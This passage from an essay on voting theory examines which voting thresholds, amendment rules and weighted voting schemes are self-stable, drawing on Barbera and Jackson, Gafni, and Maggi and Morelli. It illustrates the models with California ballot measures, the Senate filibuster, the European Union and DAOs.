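This doesn't work when the median peak is below simple majority, because a few voters are enough to replace a low threshold. The five-voter society has this problem, but its mirror image, in which each probability p becomes 1 − p, doesn't. The mirrored probabilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8 and 13/16, and the voters' peaks are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Now 4 is self-stable, since only two voters want to lower it and changing it takes four. The same reversal produces a self-stable threshold for any society that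 lacks one, so Barbera and Jackson conclude that fewer than half of all possible societies lack one. This counts a society and its mirror image equally, but real societies may resemble one more often than the other.

If the probabilities are symmetric, so that for each voter with probability p there is another with 1 − p, simple majority is self-stable. A society made up of two groups of identical voters also always has at least one self-stable threshold, though not necessarily simple majority. Roughly, the proof is that such a society could have no self-stable threshold only if each group had enough votes to overturn the other's favourite threshold. This is impossible because the two favourite thresholds are linked, since the more one group expects to be among the supporters of a change, the less the other can.

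A society may also have several self-stable thresholds with unstable ones in between. In Barbera and Jackson's third example, 5 of 16 voters have a 1% chance of favouring change and 11 have a 99% chance. The five most prefer a threshold of 14, and the eleven most prefer 6. The self-stable thresholds are 6, 12, 13 and 14. At 6, the five are one vote short of being able to raise the threshold. From 7 to 11, the other eleven have enough votes to lower it, but at 12, 13 and 14 they are too few.

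In this society, the starting threshold greatly affects how many changes pass. Almost every change passes with a threshold of 6, but only about 4% pass with a threshold of 12. The voters have the same preferences in both cases, yet neither group can change the threshold it dislikes. If the society starts with simple majority, which is 9 here, the eleven can lower it to 6, but doing so would change the outcome of only about one proposal in 6,800.

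Thresholds below simple majority have another problem, even if they are self-stable. Suppose eight of the 16 voters support a change and the threshold is six. The change passes, but the other eight have enough votes to reverse it, and so on indefinitely. A society therefore has good reason to ban thresholds below simple majority, unless the decisions are hard to reverse, such as a declaration of war or a professor's tenure, or the society controls which proposals come to a vote.

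With such a ban, every society has a self-stable threshold. Voters whose peaks were below simple majority now like simple majority best, and the median of the new peaks is self-stable. In the five-voter society, that is 3. But the ban may also remove the only self-stable threshold a society had before. Take seven voters, two with a probability of 1/4 and five with 1/2. The two have a peak of 5 and the five have a peak of 3, and only 3 is self-stable. (Barbera and Jackson give a probability of 0.3 for the first two voters, but the other five would then prefer 4, which is simple majority.)

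### Voting on the threshold after views are known

The voters could also vote on the threshold just before they vote on a proposal, once everyone's view is known. Barbera and Jackson argue that voting on the threshold this late can never make a difference.

Suppose m people want the change. If m is less than s, the change will fail, and its supporters would like to lower the threshold. But that takes s votes, and they have only m. If m is at least s, the change will pass, and its opponents would like to raise the threshold. That also takes s votes, and they have only n − m, which is less than s if s is more than half of the voters.

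The argument fails for lower thresholds, although Barbera and Jackson state it for all of them. Suppose the five voters use a threshold of 2 and two of them want a change. The other three have more than enough votes to raise the threshold to 3 and block the change, so low thresholds are fragile in this sense too.

Even for thresholds above one half, the argument assumes that the society will make only one decision. An example in the earlier version of Barbera and Jackson's paper shows what can happen when more decisions follow. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have a 1% chance of favouring change, voters 4 and 5 have 49%, and voters 6, 7 and 8 have 99%. Their peaks are 7, 5 and 2 respectively (the paper mistakenly swaps 7 and 2), and the self-stable thresholds are 5, 6 and 7.

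Suppose the threshold is 5 and voters 4, 5, 7 and 8 support a proposal, leaving it one vote short. Lowering the threshold to 4 would let it pass, but that change itself needs five votes. Voters 7 and 8 would gain both now and later. Voters 4 and 5 would win today's vote, and the lower threshold would reduce their chance of getting their way in each later vote by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Voter 6 opposes today's proposal, but she nearly always favours change, and the lower threshold would improve her chances in every later vote by about 48 percentage points. If she expects at least three more votes and cares about each as much as today's, she should help to lower the threshold and accept defeat today.

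A threshold that is self-stable when voters think only about the future can therefore be replaced when they also care about a proposal in front of them. The second case is probably more realistic, because legislatures usually debate their own rules when something important is being held up.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Koray's theorem doesn't apply here, partly because the voters always choose between two options. With three or more options, a threshold alone doesn't determine the result. Barbera and Jackson also leave out the question of who makes the proposals, which they acknowledge may matter. Someone who needs eight votes out of ten will write a different proposal from someone who needs four, so a voter's chance of liking the next proposal may depend on the threshold.

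The assumption that views are independent is harder to accept. If a million independent voters had an average probability of 1/2 of supporting any given proposal, its support would nearly always fall between 49.8% and 50.2%. Real referendum results vary far more, because voters respond to the same events and follow the same parties.

Correlated views can also give a voter two separate peaks. Suppose that, of three voters, only voter 1 supports radical proposals, only voters 2 and 3 support moderate ones, and all three support urgent ones. A threshold of 1 passes the radical proposals voter 1 wants, and a threshold of 3 blocks the moderate ones she opposes. A threshold of 2 does neither, so it is the worst of the three for her. Barbera and Jackson note that their results would still hold under milder kinds of correlation, as long as a voter remains more likely to support a proposal when it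 has more supporters.

Their voters also care as much about getting a change they want as about stopping one they don't. If voters care more about one than the other, even identical voters may want a threshold other than simple majority. Suppose an unwanted change is three times as bad for a voter as missing a wanted one. If k of n identical voters support a proposal, each has a k/n chance of being a supporter, so she wants it to pass only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one. Everyone would therefore agree on a threshold of about three quarters. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* describes protection against very harmful majority decisions as a main purpose of supermajority rules, and this calculation shows how voters could want that protection before they know who will need it.

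Barbera and Jackson find that preferences over thresholds remain single-peaked when the stakes are unequal. But voters' preferred thresholds need not track how likely they are to favour change, unless those who are more likely to favour it also care relatively more about getting it. Without that condition, a society of two groups can lack a self-stable threshold.

Voters may also differ in how they feel about risk. This can't matter in Barbera and Jackson's model, because a vote has only two possible results for each person and she wants the better one to be more likely. It does matter in the model in *Voting as a Lottery* (Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli, 2016), where voters prefer higher thresholds if they are averse to risk or losses, or pessimistic about what the majority will do, and lower ones if they feel powerful.

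The model also assumes that everyone votes and that all votes count equally. Barbera and Jackson mention two extensions from 2002. Wakayama's allows voters to abstain, and Sosnowska's allows weighted votes.

Messner and Polborn (2004), in *Voting on Majority Rules*, make a more far-reaching change by letting voters grow older. They study reforms that cost money at first and bring benefits later. Older people are more conservative about such reforms than the young, because they have less time to enjoy the benefits or because they are richer and pay more of the taxes. When the voters choose the majority that future reforms will need, a supermajority wins. A voter of median age expects that, by the time of the future votes, she will be older than the median and will favour fewer reforms than the majority does. In Barbera and Jackson's terms, she will have a lower probability of favouring change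 than most other voters, so she wants a higher threshold. Supermajorities can therefore be popular even where nobody is especially conservative today.

Instead of using the threshold voters would choose or keep, a society could apply the *maximin* criterion and pick the threshold that is best for whoever does worst under it. Coelho (2005), in *Maximin choice of voting rules for committees*, applies this criterion to the same kind of voters. He proves that at most two thresholds meet it and that at least one of these is efficient, though simple majority often does not meet it.

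In the society of 16 voters, the maximin threshold is 11. Each of the five reluctant voters gets her way about 11% of the time, compared with 1% under simple majority, and each of the other eleven gets hers about 91% of the time. At a threshold of 12, their chances would fall to about 5%. But a society that used 11 for all its decisions would not keep it, because those eleven voters have enough votes to lower the threshold to 6.

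## A separate threshold for changing the rules

The society of 16 voters could keep its maximin threshold of 11 if it required 12 votes to change it. The 11 voters who want a lower threshold would be one vote short, and the five who want a higher one would be seven short. Barbera and Jackson call such a pair of thresholds a constitution and write it (s, S). Ordinary proposals need s votes to pass, and a proposal to replace s needs S. The constitution is self-stable if there is no other threshold that S or more voters prefer to s.

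A society with a single threshold is the special case where S equals s. The five-voter society had no self-stable single threshold, but it can keep a threshold of 2 if changing it takes three votes, because only two voters want to raise it. The constitution (3, 4) is also self-stable, because only three voters would prefer a threshold of 2 and changing the rule takes four.

### Two kinds of constitution that last

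Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has at least two self-stable constitutions. One uses simple majority for ordinary business and requires unanimity to change that rule. Any proposed change has at least one opponent, because the voter most open to change won't want to raise the voting threshold and the most reluctant voter won't want to lower it. Gafni shows that with an odd number of voters, this constitution remains stable even if their views are correlated, provided they share the same beliefs about future votes.

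The other kind sets s at the median of the voters' favourite thresholds. If S is at least a majority, voters will not replace that s, even when the median is below a simple majority.

To adopt majority rule protected by unanimity, a society needs to know only how many members it has. To set the threshold at the members' median favourite, it also has to know how likely they are to favour change, and those likelihoods may shift over time. In the society of 16, the median favourite is 6, so (6, 9) is self-stable. But suppose the membership turns over until eleven voters have a 1% chance of favouring change and five have a 99% chance. The eleven now like 11 best, and they need only nine votes to raise the threshold. Majority rule protected by unanimity, (9, 16), would survive the same turnover.

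Unanimity is a blunt protection, though, because it preserves any threshold unless another is better for everyone. In the original society of 16, it preserves every threshold from 6 to 14, even though at 14 eleven of the voters get their way only about 1% of the time. Barbera and Jackson don't model why a society would want an S below unanimity, but they observe that most constitutions can realistically be amended.

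With an even number of voters, simple majority can be replaced even if changing the rule requires all but one of the votes. Suppose one of 16 voters has a 1% chance of supporting a proposal and the other fifteen each have a 99% chance. If exactly eight people support it, they almost certainly all belong to the fifteen, each of whom then has an 8/15 chance of being a supporter. So all fifteen would rather have a threshold of 8 than of 9. They would gain almost nothing, since exactly eight people would support a proposal about once in 17 billion times, but voters in the model vote for any change that benefits them, however slightly.

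### Majority rule with a two-thirds amendment rule

Many organizations decide ordinary business by simple majority and require two thirds to amend their rules. For 16 voters this is the constitution (9, 11), where ordinary business needs 9 votes and changing that threshold needs 11. This constitution would not last in the original society, because exactly 11 voters want a threshold below 9. They would lower it to 6 and stop there. Setting S, the number of votes needed to change the threshold, to 12 would prevent this.

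Barbera and Jackson give a general condition for societies with an even number of voters, n. When exactly half of the voters support a proposal, those who would probably be among the supporters want it to pass, so they would prefer a threshold one vote below simple majority. Simple majority is safe if these voters number more than n − S but fewer than S, where S is the number of votes needed to change the rule. If S is two thirds of the society, they must make up more than a third of it but less than two thirds.

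The condition limits how skewed the voters' leanings can be. It depends roughly on how many voters have above-average odds of favouring change, where a 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1. A two-thirds rule can fail if fewer than a third of the voters are much more reluctant or much more eager than everyone else, as the five reluctant voters are in the society of 16. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since sixteen identical voters don't meet it but still agree on the threshold.

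A ban on thresholds below simple majority would also protect the nine. But the eleven could try to repeal the ban, so its value depends on how many votes a repeal would take.

### School bonds in California

Until 2000, a school bond in California needed two thirds of the local vote, but the state's voters could change that requirement by simple majority. The California Budget & Policy Center found that 83% of the school bond measures defeated between 1986 and 1999 would have passed under majority rule. Earlier in 2000, voters rejected a proposal to lower the requirement to a simple majority. In November, Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55%, passed with 53.4% of the vote, too small a share to pass a school bond under either the old requirement or the new one.

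By Barbera and Jackson's own theorem, a two-thirds rule that half of the voters can amend is self-stable wherever the median voter's favourite threshold is two thirds. Their description of such a constitution as "inherently unstable" is therefore too strong. Proposition 39 also combined its lower threshold with accountability requirements, as the California State Treasurer's *1.7.6 Proposition 39 (2000), School Facilities Local Vote Act of 2000* notes, and these may have won over some voters.

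Later votes in California also count against the idea that such a rule must fall. Proposition 5, on the 2024 ballot, would have lowered the threshold for other local bonds, including those for affordable housing, from two thirds to 55%. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposition 5 ballot measure to make it easier to fund affordable housing* (2024) reported its defeat when it was trailing 56% to 44%. Opponents had campaigned against the tax increases that easier approval would bring. This fits the theory, since someone who expects to vote against most bonds should want a high threshold.

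In 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 43, which would have raised the threshold for passing local special taxes proposed by voters from a simple majority to two thirds. The day after the election, the measure was leaning towards rejection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026).

Perhaps each threshold was already close to what the median voter wanted for that kind of tax. But the same results would follow if many people vote no when they are unsure about a ballot measure, so the results are weak evidence for the theory.

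### Sixty votes in the Senate

The United States Senate passes bills by simple majority, but a minority can usually block a bill by prolonging debate (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Formally, changing the Senate's rules takes a two-thirds vote, so Barbera and Jackson describe its constitution as (60%, 67%).

In practice, the second number is lower. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) points out that the majority party could end the filibuster in a party-line vote. Senate majorities had ended it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017 by voting to overrule the presiding officer's interpretation of the rules. Overruling the officer takes only a simple majority, so the constitution is closer to (60%, 51%).

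Even so, the 60-vote threshold survived strong pressure in 2026. President Trump wanted the Republican majority to abolish it and pass a voter registration bill, but the majority leader, John Thune, said there weren't "anywhere close to the votes" (Thomas, 2026, *Sen. Thune Rules Out Filibuster Change for SAVE Act*). KIOS attributes the reluctance to senators' awareness that they could soon be in the minority. According to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026), the Democrats were preparing to take control by December and were also divided over changing the filibuster.

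Barbera and Jackson's basic model doesn't fully explain why senators keep the filibuster. If votes follow party lines and each party expects to hold the majority half the time, abolishing the filibuster would bring a senator about as many laws she dislikes as laws she likes. In the basic model she would be indifferent, but she has a reason to keep the 60-vote threshold if a law she dislikes harms her more than a law she likes helps her.

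### Getting round the higher threshold

Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. Whoever controls ordinary decisions usually controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to turn the higher-level rule into a "dead letter". For example, a majority that can't amend a constitution might appoint judges who interpret it differently, or stop funding the body that enforces it.

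The Senate's history supports this objection. When majorities overruled the presiding officer, they used an ordinary power to make changes that the written rules reserve for a two-thirds vote. In 2026, Republicans tried to fund immigration enforcement through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster. This approach leaves the 60-vote threshold in place but stops it from applying to an important subject.

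Gafni allows for exceptions where the constitution is "carefully constructed". For instance, a society could require S votes to appoint the judges who decide what counts as an amendment, or to declare an emergency. This makes evasion harder, but it also lets a minority veto more of the society's ordinary business, including necessary appointments.

The theory still applies where evasion is possible, as long as S is the number of votes it actually takes to change the rule. Suppose the society of 16 has the constitution (9, 12), but nine voters can appoint a court that will ignore the 12-vote requirement. Its real constitution is then (9, 9), and the eleven voters can lower the threshold to 6. If the society checked only whether (9, 12) was self-stable, it would overestimate how safe its voting rule was.

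### What protects S

Even without such tricks, a society can vote to change S. Barbera and Jackson assume in effect that S also applies to changes to itself, which gives S some protection. Suppose the eleven voters propose to lower S from 12 to 11 so that they can then lower s. This proposal also needs 12 votes, and the other five voters have good reason to refuse. In general, the people who would gain from using a lower S to replace s already want to replace s, and if the constitution is self-stable, there are fewer than S of them.

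If fewer than S votes can change S, S protects s only until enough people decide to change both. A third threshold could protect S, but it would need protection too.

Voters sometimes decide on S directly. Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* that in November 2026, voters in North Dakota and South Dakota refused to raise the requirement for amending their state constitutions to 60%. In Barbera and Jackson's model, there is little reason to raise S if the constitution is already self-stable, because nobody has the votes to change s anyway, so someone who wants to raise S must expect voters' views or the makeup of the electorate to change.

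California nearly voted on a different kind of protection. A proposed amendment known as ACA 13 would have required any initiative that raised a voting threshold in the state constitution to pass by that same threshold. In the example given in California Special Districts Association's *Protect and Retain the Majority Vote Act (ACA 13)*, an initiative requiring two thirds for future votes would itself have needed two thirds. Ballotpedia reports that the rule would have applied to initiatives on the same ballot, including one to require two thirds for local taxes. Just before the deadline in June 2026, state leaders and that initiative's backers agreed to withdraw both measures and replace them with Proposition 43, according to the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen.

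ACA 13 would have covered initiatives but not amendments proposed by the legislature, such as Proposition 43, which needed only a simple majority. A simple majority could also have repealed ACA 13 itself.

### When nobody can enforce the vote

We have assumed so far that the losing side accepts the result of a vote. Sovereign states may not. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) study which voting rules can work when no outside authority can make states comply.

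In their model, governments vote on a series of joint actions, such as a common tariff, each of which succeeds only if every member takes part. When they choose the voting rule, they all face the same prospects and don't know which future actions they will favour. A government that loses a vote can refuse to take part, but the others then stop cooperating for good. It complies if

cost of taking part ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average value of a future decision

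where δ is the weight it gives the next decision relative to the present one.

Suppose there are ten governments, and each has an independent 50% chance of favouring any action. An action brings each supporter a net gain of 4 and each opponent a net loss of 5, so it benefits the group if at least six support it. Under simple majority, a decision is worth about 0.37 to each government on average, compared with 0.004 under unanimity. But an outvoted government can save 5 by refusing to take part. It complies only if it values all future decisions together at least as much as about 14 decisions today, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.93.

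If the governments are less patient than this, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity, under which no government ever has to act against its own interest. Raising the threshold to seven, eight or nine wouldn't help, because an outvoted government would still save 5 by refusing, and the organization would be worth less to it. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either unanimity or the one the members would choose with perfect enforcement.

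In the model, majority rule is easier to sustain when governments usually agree, because agreement makes the organization more valuable and so gives its members more to lose. If the ten governments almost always agreed, majority rule would last as long as an outvoted government valued the future at least as much as two or three decisions today.

Higher stakes have the opposite effect, because they increase the temptation to defect. An organization may therefore be able to use majority rule for technical matters but need unanimity for sensitive ones. Maggi and Morelli give the example of the European Union, which decides most issues by some form of majority but requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members.

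They also explain why organizations tend to move from unanimity to majority rule but not back. The European Union has made this switch in several policy areas, and the International Standards Organization made it in the 1970s. In the model, an organization can turn down new members, so being able to expand never makes it less valuable. As it grows, it may become valuable enough for outvoted governments to comply. In Barbera and Jackson's theory, a society that needs unanimity to give up unanimity will do so only if every member prefers the new rule.

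Maggi and Morelli built their model to explain patterns like these, so the examples don't test it independently. The European Union also doesn't fit the model neatly, because the model assumes no outside enforcement, while the EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that break EU law.

Their members have equal votes, whereas many international organizations give some countries more power than others. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) studies a similar problem of repeated cooperation without requiring equal votes, and finds that the best stable arrangement is equivalent to a system of weighted votes. In some cases, the weights resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

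## Rules that give voters unequal power

In Barbera and Jackson's model, voters can change how many votes a proposal needs, but not whose votes count. Many real groups can change both. For example, a company can issue shares that carry extra votes, and a parliament can narrow the right to vote. If five people decide everything by simple majority, three of them can vote to disenfranchise the other two.

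### From five voters to one

Suppose each of the five voters is equally likely to favour or oppose any future proposal, and their views are independent. Under majority rule, a voter gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her. The four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and at least two of them agree with her in 11, so her chance is 11/16, or about 69%.

Voters 1, 2 and 3 now propose to decide everything by majority among themselves. Each of them would then get her way 3/4 of the time, because she would need only one of the other two to agree with her. Voters 4 and 5 would get their way only 1/2 of the time, because the results would no longer depend on their votes. Three voters gain and two lose, so the change passes 3 to 2.

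| Who can pass a proposal | Each insider's chance | Each outsider's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | 11/16 | (no outsiders) |
| Any two of voters 1, 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Voters 1 and 2 together | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Either voter 1 or voter 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Voter 1 alone | 1 | 1/2 |

Power doesn't concentrate any further so easily. Voters 1 and 2 have the votes to drop voter 3 and require that they both agree to any proposal, but neither would gain. They would still win whenever they agreed, and when they disagreed the proposal would fail, so the one who opposed it would win. Each would get their way 3/4 of the time, as before. The change would pass only if both voted for it despite being indifferent.

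Voter 1 would next like to rule alone, but she needs voter 2's consent, and voter 2 would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. She can avoid needing that consent if the two first agree that either of them may pass a proposal without the other. This change also leaves both at 3/4, so again it passes only if indifferent voters support it. Voter 1 can then make herself dictator with her own vote.

There is no shorter way to reach a dictatorship. A dictatorship gives everyone except the dictator a 1/2 chance, and under the rules in the table, anyone with any influence has a better chance. Everyone with influence, apart from the future dictator, therefore votes against it. A voter can become dictator only under a rule that already lets her pass proposals alone.

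Larger groups can also shrink to three voters. With 101 voters, each gets her way 54.0% of the time under majority rule. If 51 of them exclude the other 50, that rises to 55.6% for each of the 51. Then 26 of the 51 can exclude the other 25, and the group can keep shrinking to 14, 8, 5 and 3. Everyone who votes for a step gains from it. But the first gain is so small that a real majority might not think it worth angering the other 50. Gafni's model of such changes leaves out rebellion and every other form of power that the rules don't grant.

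### Weighted votes

A *weighted majority rule* gives each voter a number of votes and passes a proposal if its supporters together hold enough of them, as at a shareholders' meeting. Excluding a voter is the same as giving her zero votes.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a classic argument for such rules. Suppose someone assigns a weight to each voter's chance of getting her way and wants to maximize the weighted sum of those chances. The best rule sides with whichever side has more total weight on each proposal, so it is a weighted majority rule with those same weights. A rule is therefore efficient, meaning that no other rule could help one voter without hurting another, only if it is a weighted majority rule with a threshold of half the total weight.

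Simple majority among the five is efficient by this standard, but so are the trio (with weights 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the dictatorship (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). So one can't object to the slide on grounds of efficiency.

Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, extended Barbera and Jackson's test to this larger class and found that only a few rules, all of a particular form, are self-stable. According to Gafni, these rules give some voters a veto and the rest equal votes, and a proposal passes only if every veto holder and a certain number of the other voters support it.

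Unanimity fits this description, since it gives everyone a veto, but Gafni doubts that it would last. In the five-voter example, each voter gets her way only 17/32 of the time under unanimity, so all five would vote for simple majority. Gafni also cites the replacement of the Articles of Confederation by the United States Constitution, which needed ratification by only nine of the 13 states. The example is awkward because the Constitution took effect without the unanimous consent that the Articles required for amendments. The European Union's moves from unanimity to majority voting are a better example, since every member had to agree to them.

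Whether unanimity lasts depends on what the voters expect. If voter 1 expects to usually be the only one opposing what the others propose, unanimity is the best rule for her and she will refuse to give it up.

Hermida-Rivera's *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) instead assumes that voters want power. A minimal winning coalition is a group that can pass a proposal but could not if any member left. A rule is stable in this sense if no other rule would be at least as good for everyone in such a coalition and better for some of them. Gafni reports that among weighted rules, under some further conditions, only dictatorships are stable.

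### What Gafni's voters believe

In Gafni's model, a voting rule *f* can be any procedure that turns a list of yes and no votes into a decision. The voters share a belief F, which gives the probability of every possible division between supporters and opponents. As in Barbera and Jackson's model, each voter judges the rule by her chance of getting the outcome she wants.

The rule f is *self-maintaining* under F if no alternative can replace it in a vote that uses f. This is close to Barbera and Jackson's self-stability, except that the alternatives don't have to treat voters equally.

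Gafni tests rules under three assumptions about F. A rule passes the optimistic test if it survives under at least one belief, and the pessimistic test if it survives under all of them. The third test assumes independent views, as in the five-voter example. That example also showed that indifferent voters matter, so Gafni considers both the case where they may vote either way and the case where they always vote to keep the current rule.

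The table gives the results for rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous vote always decides.

| Belief | Survivors if indifferent voters may vote for change | Survivors if indifferent voters keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one belief | Every rule that never lets two opposing camps both pass proposals | At least the same rules |
| Every belief | None | Dictatorships, trios and quasi-dictatorships |
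| Independent, evenly split views | Dictatorships | With three to five voters, the same as in the row above |

In a *quasi-dictatorship*, one voter can veto any proposal but needs the support of at least one of certain partners to pass one. The smallest example has two voters, who must both agree.

Almost any reasonable rule passes the optimistic test. Gafni's proof lists all the ways the voters could divide over a measure and gives each one more weight than all the later ones combined. When someone proposes a new rule, the voters then care only about the first division on the list where the two rules give different results. If the present rule passes the measure there, the measure's opponents want the new rule, but they can't outvote a group that is able to pass measures. If the present rule rejects the measure, its supporters want the new rule, but they lack the votes to adopt it. A rule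 may therefore pass this test only because the proof assumes beliefs that nobody holds.

The pessimistic test is too strict if indifferent voters may vote for change. Suppose everyone is certain how the next vote will divide, and someone proposes a rule that differs from the present one only for other divisions. Both rules would give the same result, so everyone is indifferent and any coalition might vote for the change. Even a dictator could vote herself out of power. A theory that predicts this of every dictator isn't very useful, though Gafni mentions that the Roman emperor Diocletian gave up his title voluntarily.

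If indifferent voters keep the present rule, the pessimistic test becomes more informative. Simple majority among five voters fails it. Suppose everyone expects that exactly two of voters 1, 2 and 3 will support each future proposal, with each pair equally likely, and that voters 4 and 5 will oppose it. Majority rule rejects all these proposals, so voters 1, 2 and 3 each get their way only a third of the time. If they took control and passed these proposals, each would get their way two thirds of the time. By the same argument, any rule with a minimal winning coalition of three or more voters fails the test.

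If two voters always get their way when they agree, a new rule can help one of them only where they disagree, at the other's expense, so it can't make both better off. Every change to a trio or a quasi-dictatorship needs the votes of two such people. This is why the only weighted rules that survive are those whose minimal winning coalitions have at most two members.

If voters' views are independent and evenly split, and indifferent voters are free to vote for change, only dictatorships survive, and a series of changes can turn any other rule into one. Koray found that only dictatorships pass a different test, which is whether a rule chooses itself.

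Gafni's result holds only if all the rules in between are available. If voters may propose only weighted rules that require more than half of the total weight, they can't adopt the rule that lets either of two people act alone. A quasi-dictatorship in which anyone else can be the partner then also survives. It differs only slightly from dictatorship, since with five voters the most powerful one gets her way 31/32 of the time and the others 17/32 each.

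### Why equal votes made majority rule look safe

Barbera and Jackson's identical voters all prefer simple majority because it gives them, as a group, the best chance of getting their way. Majority rule still does so in the five-voter example, where an average of 3.44 people get their way on each proposal, compared with 3.25 under the trio and 3 under a dictator.

When a rule has to treat everyone alike, identical voters share this total equally, so nobody can gain unless the total rises. Once a rule can favour some voters, three of them can take a larger share of a smaller total, gaining 1/16 each while the other two lose 3/16 each. Majority rule was safe in Barbera and Jackson's model because nobody could propose such a rule, not because the voters valued equality.

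Gafni suggests that majority rule wins there because the voters disregard minority rights, which a higher threshold would protect better. I think this is too harsh. Identical voters all face the same risk of being outvoted, so a voter who prefers majority rule gives up as much protection as she takes from anyone else. A takeover is different because the same two people lose every time.

Gafni had decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) in mind. Members of a DAO hold tokens that carry votes, and software on a blockchain enforces the rules. Research that Gafni cites found that in four large DAOs, the top three or four token holders could together decide almost every vote. This fits the model's predictions but is weak evidence for its mechanism, because people can buy tokens, so power can become concentrated without anyone voting to change the rule. Other work that Gafni cites found that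 in over 14% of motions, the balance of tokens had shifted shortly before the decision, which suggests trading.

### When outsiders' judgment is useful

A small group that excludes everyone else also loses their knowledge. Gafni adds this cost in a simpler model, where a ruling group of i members can grow or shrink but always takes people in the same order. A member's utility is

λ/i + (1 − λ) × Pr(a majority of the group makes the right decision)

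and outsiders get only the second part. The first part is a member's share of the spoils, and λ is the importance of the spoils relative to good decisions. Each member judges correctly with a probability p above one half, so larger groups usually decide better.

If only the spoils matter, just over half of any group of three or more will always want to exclude the rest, so only groups of one or two are stable. If only good decisions matter, the whole society rules. If both matter, a large committee can be stable, as can a dictatorship and a group of two or three. For example, when λ and p are both 0.6, Gafni finds a stable committee of 217. Cutting it to 109 would double the remaining members' shares, but those shares are very small, and the chance of a right decision would fall from about 99.9% to about 98%. The members would lose more from worse decisions than they would gain from larger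 shares, so the committee stays as it is.

A dictator would do even better than the members of this committee, but becoming one would require the votes of a majority who would lose by it. The stable committee shrinks and eventually disappears as the spoils become more important or individuals become better judges. When several sizes are stable, the group's starting size affects which one it reaches.

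### Voters who look ahead

So far the voters have compared each new rule only with their current one. This can be foolish. Once the pair let either partner act alone, whoever moves first can become dictator. If they had thought one step ahead, they would have kept the requirement for both signatures.

In a revised version of the paper, Gafni calculates what happens when voters with independent, evenly split views judge a change by where it would eventually lead. With four voters, 80 rules never let two opposing camps both pass proposals. If indifferent voters keep the rule they have, 30 of these rules survive when voters are short-sighted, and ten more survive when voters look ahead.

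In one of the ten, voters 1 and 2 can pass a proposal together, and voters 3 and 4 can pass one with the help of either voter 1 or voter 2. Voters 1 and 2 get their way 3/4 of the time, and voters 3 and 4 get theirs 5/8 of the time. Suppose someone proposes a new rule under which a proposal passes if voter 1 and either voter 3 or voter 4 support it, or if voters 2, 3 and 4 all do. Voter 1 would rise to 13/16, and voters 3 and 4 to 11/16. Voters 1, 3 and 4 have enough votes to adopt the new rule, and will do so if they are short-sighted.

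But the new rule lets voters 2, 3 and 4 form a trio without voter 1. All three would then have 3/4, nobody could dislodge them, and voter 1 would be left with 1/2. If voter 1 foresees this, she votes against the first change and the original rule survives. The least powerful voters fare better under the original rule than under any of the 30 rules that survive when voters don't look ahead.

Five voters with foresight can also keep a rule that gives one of them two votes and the others one each, and requires four of the six votes to pass a proposal. The favoured voter gets her way 81% of the time and the others 62.5%. The group as a whole does better under this rule than under a trio, but worse than under simple majority.

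Simple majority remains unstable even when voters look ahead. The three voters who exclude the other two have no reason to worry about a further change, because a trio is stable as long as indifferent voters keep the rule. Looking ahead protects a rule only if the voters tempted to change it could be harmed by a later change.

### Entrenching equal votes

A society could try to stop the slide by making it harder to change who counts than to pass ordinary proposals. Gafni found that unanimity can protect simple majority, whatever belief the voters share. The same holds for any weighted majority rule that never produces a tie, as long as indifferent voters vote to keep the rule. Any alternative must sometimes let the side with less total weight win, so it can't raise the weighted total of the voters' chances of getting their way. At least one voter therefore doesn't gain from the change, and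 under unanimity she can block it.

With five voters and evenly split views, requiring four votes to change the rule would also protect simple majority. Under simple majority, each voter already has an 11/16 chance of getting their way, and even a rule designed purely for four of the voters could not raise their average chance above that. So four voters can't all gain by excluding the fifth.

In a large society, a typical amendment rule offers much less protection. If 101 voters require a two-thirds vote to change whose votes count, 68 of them can exclude the other 33 and raise their own chances of getting the outcome they want from 54.0% to 54.8%. In this model, preventing every such takeover requires at least 100 of the 101 votes. The gains are tiny, so a lower requirement would work if voters cared slightly about equality or if the change were slightly difficult to make.

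Before the five voters know who might form a trio, all of them would vote for a guarantee of equal votes, which rules out takeovers. A voter with a 3/5 chance of being an insider can expect to get her way 65% of the time after a takeover (3/5 × 3/4 + 2/5 × 1/2), compared with 69% under majority rule. Once voters 1, 2 and 3 know they can form the trio, they would vote against the guarantee, because each would get her way 75% of the time after a takeover.

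Timing also matters because requiring unanimity protects the trio if it has already taken over, since the trio's rule is also a weighted majority rule without ties. Voters 4 and 5 could then recover their votes only with the consent of all three people who took them away.

Under the pessimistic test, some rules can't survive under any amendment procedure. Suppose nine voters need seven votes to pass anything, and they expect every proposal to have the support of two out of three equal blocs. Each proposal gets six votes and fails, so every voter gets her way only a third of the time. If any two blocs could pass a proposal, everyone would get her way two thirds of the time. All nine would vote for this change, so it would pass even if it required unanimity.

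An ordinary majority may also be able to get round a guarantee of equal votes, as it can other amendment rules. Gafni gives the example of a DAO that votes to pay interest on its tokens. The proposal is about money, but each payment gives the largest holders the most new votes.

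## Voting on rules for choosing rules, level after level

An amendment rule can protect equal votes only while the group keeps it, and anyone who dislikes the rule can ask how the group chose it. The models so far mostly cover only one or two such questions. We can find out whether asking more would settle anything by numbering the levels of choice and working out the result at each level, starting from the lowest.

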